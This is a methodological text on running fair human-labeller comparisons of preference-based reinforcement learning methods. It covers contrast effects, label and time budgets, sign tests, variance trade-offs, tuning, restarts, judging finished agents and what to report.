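Stored labels let researchers repeat training runs without collecting new ones. Kharyal and colleagues collected ratings from eight people and trained five reward models per participant, each with its own agent. But the choice of clips can determine which method performs best. Taranovic and colleagues' method, PAWS, gives every step in a clip the same weight when it trains the policy. The researchers took clips from four policies, ranging from poor to good, so the quality within each clip was fairly steady. Some earlier studies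 made their poorer clips by adding random noise to an expert's actions. Taranovic and colleagues expect that weighting steps individually would probably work better on such clips.

A comparison on stored labels also can't test how a method chooses its queries, or whether new labels would correct its mistakes. If there are many baselines, it makes sense to compare them all on stored labels first, then run the best one against the new method in pooled sessions.

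### When one method's clips change the standard for the other's

After watching one agent land several clean backflips, a labeller may judge two clumsy attempts by the other agent equally bad. A labeller who had seen only the clumsy agent might have noticed that one attempt rotated further.

Suppose a labeller judges backflips on a mental scale from 0 to 10 and declares a tie when two clips differ by less than a tenth of the range they have been seeing. The weaker agent's clips are spread evenly between 0 and 2. If the labeller sees only those clips, a difference below 0.2 counts as a tie, which happens in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of pairs. If the pool also contains a stronger agent whose clips are spread evenly between 0 and 10, a difference below 1 counts as a tie. The labeller then declares ties in 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the weaker agent's pairs and 19% of the stronger agent's.

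The effect could also go the other way, since seeing good flips may teach the labeller what to look for and so improve the labels on the weaker agent. In either case, the pooled experiment measures how the methods perform when one person labels both, and each might do better or worse with its own labeller.

No labelling experiment described here measures this kind of contrast, and the related evidence is indirect. Bylinskii and colleagues list learning, fatigue and context effects as reasons to shuffle images. Shuffling can't prevent contrast between methods, though, because each method's clips still appear among the other's. Kharyal and colleagues' rating method lets the rating levels change during training because people adjust their internal standards over time, and they cite research on how patients rate their own fatigue and quality of life. A comparison between two clips of the same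 agent should be less sensitive to contrast than a rating, since a harsher standard lowers both clips. Any effect would probably appear in ties and skips.

A small test with stored clips could show whether to pool labellers across the agents being compared on a particular task. The experimenter saves 40 pairs of clips from the weaker agent and recruits two groups of new labellers. One group sees these pairs mixed with others from the same agent, and the other sees them mixed with pairs from the stronger agent. If the second group declares many more ties on the 40 pairs, separate labellers for each agent would be safer.

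### Equal labels, equal minutes or equal training

Two methods can receive equal numbers of labels but unequal amounts of human time. Suppose both ask ten queries per session. Method A's queries take 4 seconds each, with a session every 100,000 training steps. Method B's queries take 8 seconds each, with a session every 50,000 steps. These invented scores show how the stopping point can change the winner:

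| Both methods stop after | Method A's score | Method B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels | 60, after 1 million steps | 70, after 500,000 steps | B |
| 800 seconds of labelling | 80, with 200 labels | 70, with 100 labels | A |
| 1 million training steps | 60, with 100 labels | 82, with 200 labels | B |

All three results come from the same pair of learning curves. If people are the scarce resource, labelling time is the best basis for comparison, unless they have to wait between sessions, in which case attendance time is better. Training steps matter more on a real robot, which wears out and can't run faster than real time. The experimenter should choose one budget before the first run and log the others, so that readers can redraw the curves against them.

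Published label budgets don't always measure the same thing. In Kharyal and colleagues' tests with simulated feedback, one unit of budget covered either a rating of one clip or a comparison of two, so a person would have had to watch twice as many clips for the comparison methods.

Labels from earlier tasks are easier to miss. Hejna and Sadigh gave their method and PEBBLE equal numbers of human labels, but they had pretrained their own reward model for the robot arm on 1.5 million scripted queries (ten tasks, with 25 variations of each and 6,000 queries per variation). That is reasonable for a laboratory that already has reward functions for similar tasks, but one without them can't expect the same result from 64 human labels.

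A method's lead is more convincing if it holds at different label budgets. Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE in scripted tests on three tasks, with 20% or 30% of labels wrong and two label budgets. In five of the six combinations of task and error rate, RIME with the smaller budget beat PEBBLE with twice as many labels. In those five, RIME would still be ahead at equal labelling time even if each of its queries took twice as long to label.

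A fair comparison also needs a rule for whether skipped queries count toward the budget. Suppose labellers skip 10% of method A's queries and 40% of method B's. If the budget is 100 queries shown, A gets 90 usable answers and B gets 60. If the budget is 100 usable answers, A has to show about 111 queries and B about 167. At 4 seconds per query, labellers spend 7.4 minutes on A and 11.1 on B.

It is usually fairer to count skips against a method, as Hejna and Sadigh did, because skips take people's time and a method should be penalized for producing unanswerable queries. Ties count as answers. A query skipped because a video didn't load should be replaced and not counted.

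### How many labellers are enough

Small numbers of labellers and runs are common in published human experiments:

| Experiment | Labellers | Runs with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, benchmark tasks | Contractors, or one author on two tasks | One per task |
| Hejna and Sadigh, main test | One expert | Two per method for each task |
| Hejna and Sadigh, Reacher | Four | One per method for each person |
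| Cheng and colleagues, backflip | Five students | One per method for each student |

A single run per method gives no measure of chance variation, and two runs aren't much better. With two, the clearest possible result is that both runs of one method beat both runs of the other, and chance alone would produce that one time in three.

The simplest test for several labellers is the sign test, which counts how many people's results favour each method. If the methods are equally good, each labeller is equally likely to favour either. The chance that five labellers all favour the same one is

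p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

The factor of 2 is there because a unanimous result could favour either method. Five labellers therefore cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold on this test, even if they all agree. Six who all agree give p = 0.031. Getting below 0.05 takes nine labellers if one dissents and twelve if two do. All four people in Hejna and Sadigh's Reacher test got better results with the new method, which gives p = 0.125. In the study of group comparisons, seven of ten people trained a better agent with the new screen, which gives p = 0.34.

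Unlike the sign test, a paired t-test uses the size of each difference, so it can detect an effect with fewer people. However, it assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with only five. With five labellers, the t-test reaches p = 0.05 only if the average difference is at least 1.24 times the standard deviation of the differences.

### Choosing between more labellers and more runs

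Suppose L labellers each serve both methods, with S runs per method. For each labeller, the experimenter averages the S scores for each method and subtracts one average from the other. Three steps give the variance of the overall result:

1. Some people's labels suit one method more than others' do, so the true gap between the methods differs from labeller to labeller. Call the variance of that gap V, the labeller-by-method variance.
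2. Chance makes runs differ even with the same labeller and method. If a single run has variance R, an average of S runs has variance R/S, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2R/S.
3. One labeller's measured difference therefore has variance V + 2R/S, and averaging over L independent labellers divides this by L.

variance of the mean paired difference = (V + 2R/S) / L

If a labeller makes the agents from both methods better or worse by the same amount, the subtraction cancels that effect, so it adds nothing to this variance. This is the main advantage of having each person label for both methods.

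Adding labellers reduces the variance from differences between labellers and from differences between runs, while adding runs per labeller reduces only the latter. In an online experiment every run needs its own labels, so 15 labellers with one run per method do the same total amount of labelling as 5 labellers with three runs per method. The result from 15 labellers is always at least as precise.

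Scripted runs can provide an estimate of R. On Cheng and colleagues' two-legged walking task, with 1,000 labels of which 20% were wrong, RIME scored 894 with a standard deviation of 80, and PEBBLE scored 656 with a standard deviation of 158. Since the two methods vary by different amounts, the sum of their variances, 80² + 158² = 31,364, takes the place of 2R. V has to come from a pilot or an assumption. If the true gap has a standard deviation of 100 points between labellers, V is 10,000, and the standard error (the square root of the variance above) is:

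| Labellers (L) | Runs per method for each labeller (S) | Pairs of runs to label | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 91 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 72 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 64 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 64 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 53 |

With five labellers, the standard error can't fall below 45, however many runs each person labels. A study with one run per method would need about 8 labellers to have an 80% chance of detecting RIME's 238-point lead at the 0.05 level, and about 25 for a lead half that size.

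Recruiting and briefing take time, which is an argument for asking each person to do more. If briefing takes b minutes and labelling a pair of runs takes t minutes, the most efficient number of runs is

S = √(2R × b / (V × t))

With 30 minutes of briefing and 20 minutes per pair, this gives about 2.2. The gain over a single run is small. In ten hours of people's time, 12 labellers with one run per method give a standard error of 59, and 8 labellers with two runs give 57. The better reason for a second run is that it lets the experimenter separate V from R.

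Using a separate group of labellers for each method makes the comparison much less precise, because differences between people no longer cancel out. If people's average results with the same method have a standard deviation of 150 points, two groups of five give a standard error of 124 points. Having ten people each label for both methods gives a standard error of 64 points, but each person labels twice as much.

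With stored labels, extra runs take only computing time, so S can be large. Kharyal and colleagues trained five agents per participant on the same 100 ratings, which averages out some of the chance variation in training but not the variation from which clips people happened to rate. R from such a study may therefore be too low for planning an online study.

In both that study and the PAWS experiment, each method used labels from every labeller, yet both groups of researchers used a t-test for unrelated groups. A paired test would usually have been more sensitive. Taranovic and colleagues corrected for 24 comparisons, which lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0021. A sign test needs at least ten labellers to meet that threshold, even if they all favour the same method (p = 0.00195 with ten).

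### Settings and restarts

Human labels are too expensive to use for tuning, so researchers usually choose a method's settings with scripted teachers. This is fair if they tune every method equally. Cheng and colleagues tried 15 values across four of RIME's settings on a walking task with 30% random errors. They tuned one setting of the rival method RUNE but kept PEBBLE's original settings.

Choosing the best of several values makes a method look better than it is. Suppose four values are equally good, and the experimenter tests each with five runs that have a standard deviation of 139, as RIME's did in this condition. The best average will be about 64 points too high by luck. Running the chosen value again with new random seeds removes this advantage.

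Settings that work for random errors may be wrong for human labellers. RIME reverses a label when the reward model gave the labeller's choice less than a 0.1% chance. If a program is flipping labels at random, a label that unlikely is probably a mistake. But a person with a consistent, unusual idea of a good backflip will also choose labels the model rates as unlikely, and reversing those labels would train it against what the person wants.

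Researchers sometimes change the baseline as well. Hejna and Sadigh improved PEBBLE's results by shortening its clips and asking for labels more often. They also left out its exploration phase because the phase had made little difference on robot-arm tasks. Kharyal and colleagues tried their method's feedback schedule on the baselines, found it made them worse, and let each method keep its best configuration. Such changes can be reasonable, but readers need to know about them because "PEBBLE" can then refer to several different programs.

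All settings should be final before the first human session, even if they turn out to be imperfect. Taranovic and colleagues kept the settings from their scripted tests for their human experiment, including one that limited the share of the data with a real influence on the policy to 10%. In the scripted tests, 10% had worked best with 500 labels, but a much higher share was better with 50, the number each person provided. PAWS may therefore have done slightly worse than it could have, but that is better than tuning it on the same human answers used to test it.

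Restarting only one method's failed runs makes that method look better than it is and hides some of the human work. If 30% of its runs fail and the experimenter restarts each one once, the method uses 30% more labels, but a graph of only the final runs won't show the extra labels.

The average should include runs in which the agent lies on the floor until the end of training. When a technical fault forces a restart, the report should still include the labels from the abandoned run. The number of labellers should not depend on the results, because an experimenter who recruits five people, sees a promising result and then adds more until p falls below 0.05 will find false differences more than 5% of the time.

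### Judging the finished agents

Benchmark studies usually score agents with the task's hidden reward function. These scores are easy to compute, repeatable and unaffected by the method's name. They are less suitable when labellers want something other than what the function rewards. In the RIME experiment, nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with the backflip formula used for scoring, so an agent that did exactly what its student wanted could still have scored badly.

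A success rate can also hide differences in how agents complete a task. In Hejna and Sadigh's human experiment, PEBBLE made some progress at closing a door, which they suggest is because an agent can succeed by slamming its arm into it. Their own method encouraged the agent to grasp the handle first. Both behaviours count as success if the door ends up closed, but people would probably prefer the agent to use the handle.

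People can instead compare the finished agents without knowing which method trained them. A fair comparison needs judges who didn't label during training. Christiano and colleagues judged the backflip informally by eye.

Each pair of videos should start from the same position and show two agents trained by the same labeller, one with each method. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend choosing examples at random, since hand-picked ones may show only an agent's best moments. They also suggest randomising the side and order, including a few pairs with an obvious answer, and asking people why they made their choices. The question should be specific, such as "Which robot does the better backflip?" If asked only "Which is better?", one judge might go by speed and another by how clean the landing is.

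Judging the videos takes little time compared with training. With five labellers, 20 pairs of videos for each labeller and three judges, there are 300 judgements. At 20 seconds per judgement, each judge works for about 33 minutes. The 300 judgements aren't independent, because they all concern the same five pairs of agents, so the sign test still has only five data points, one for each labeller.

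The original labellers can also judge the agents they trained. They are the best people to ask whether an agent learned what they wanted, but they may recognise its habits from training. If the formula, the outside judges and the labellers disagree, all three results are worth reporting, because the disagreement may show what the formula left out.

The comparison also depends on when each agent is scored. Taranovic and colleagues averaged each score over eight neighbouring evaluations and reported the highest result. Picking the highest result favours noisier methods and those with more evaluations. Their settings list an evaluation every 250 steps for PAWS and every 5,000 for the baselines, so the number of evaluations per method would help readers judge the comparison. Scoring every agent at one training step chosen in advance is safer.

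### What to report

A reader who wants to judge or repeat a comparison needs the following:

- **Labellers:** how many started and finished, their connection to the researchers, their instructions, and the reasons for any exclusions.
- **Design:** which labellers served which methods, in what order, and whether they saw both methods' clips in the same session.
- **Blinding:** who knew the method, and how well labellers could guess it afterwards.
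- **Queries:** how each method chose them, with separate counts of queries shown, preferences, ties and skips for each method.
- **Budgets:** the labelling time, attendance time and training steps behind every score, along with any labels from earlier tasks.
- **Runs:** the number per labeller and method, with each labeller's results shown separately as well as the average.
- **Settings:** the values tried for each method, the teacher used to choose them, any changes to a baseline, and the date when the settings became final.
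- **Restarts:** every abandoned run, the reason for stopping it, and the labels it used.
- **Outcome:** the scoring formula, how often labellers disagreed with it, the training step at which scoring took place, and the exact question put to any judges.
- **Statistics:** the test, what counted as one data point, the number of comparisons, and whether the researchers fixed the number of labellers in advance.
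- **Data:** the clips, labels and timestamps, with labellers' identities removed, so that other researchers can at least reuse them as stored labels.
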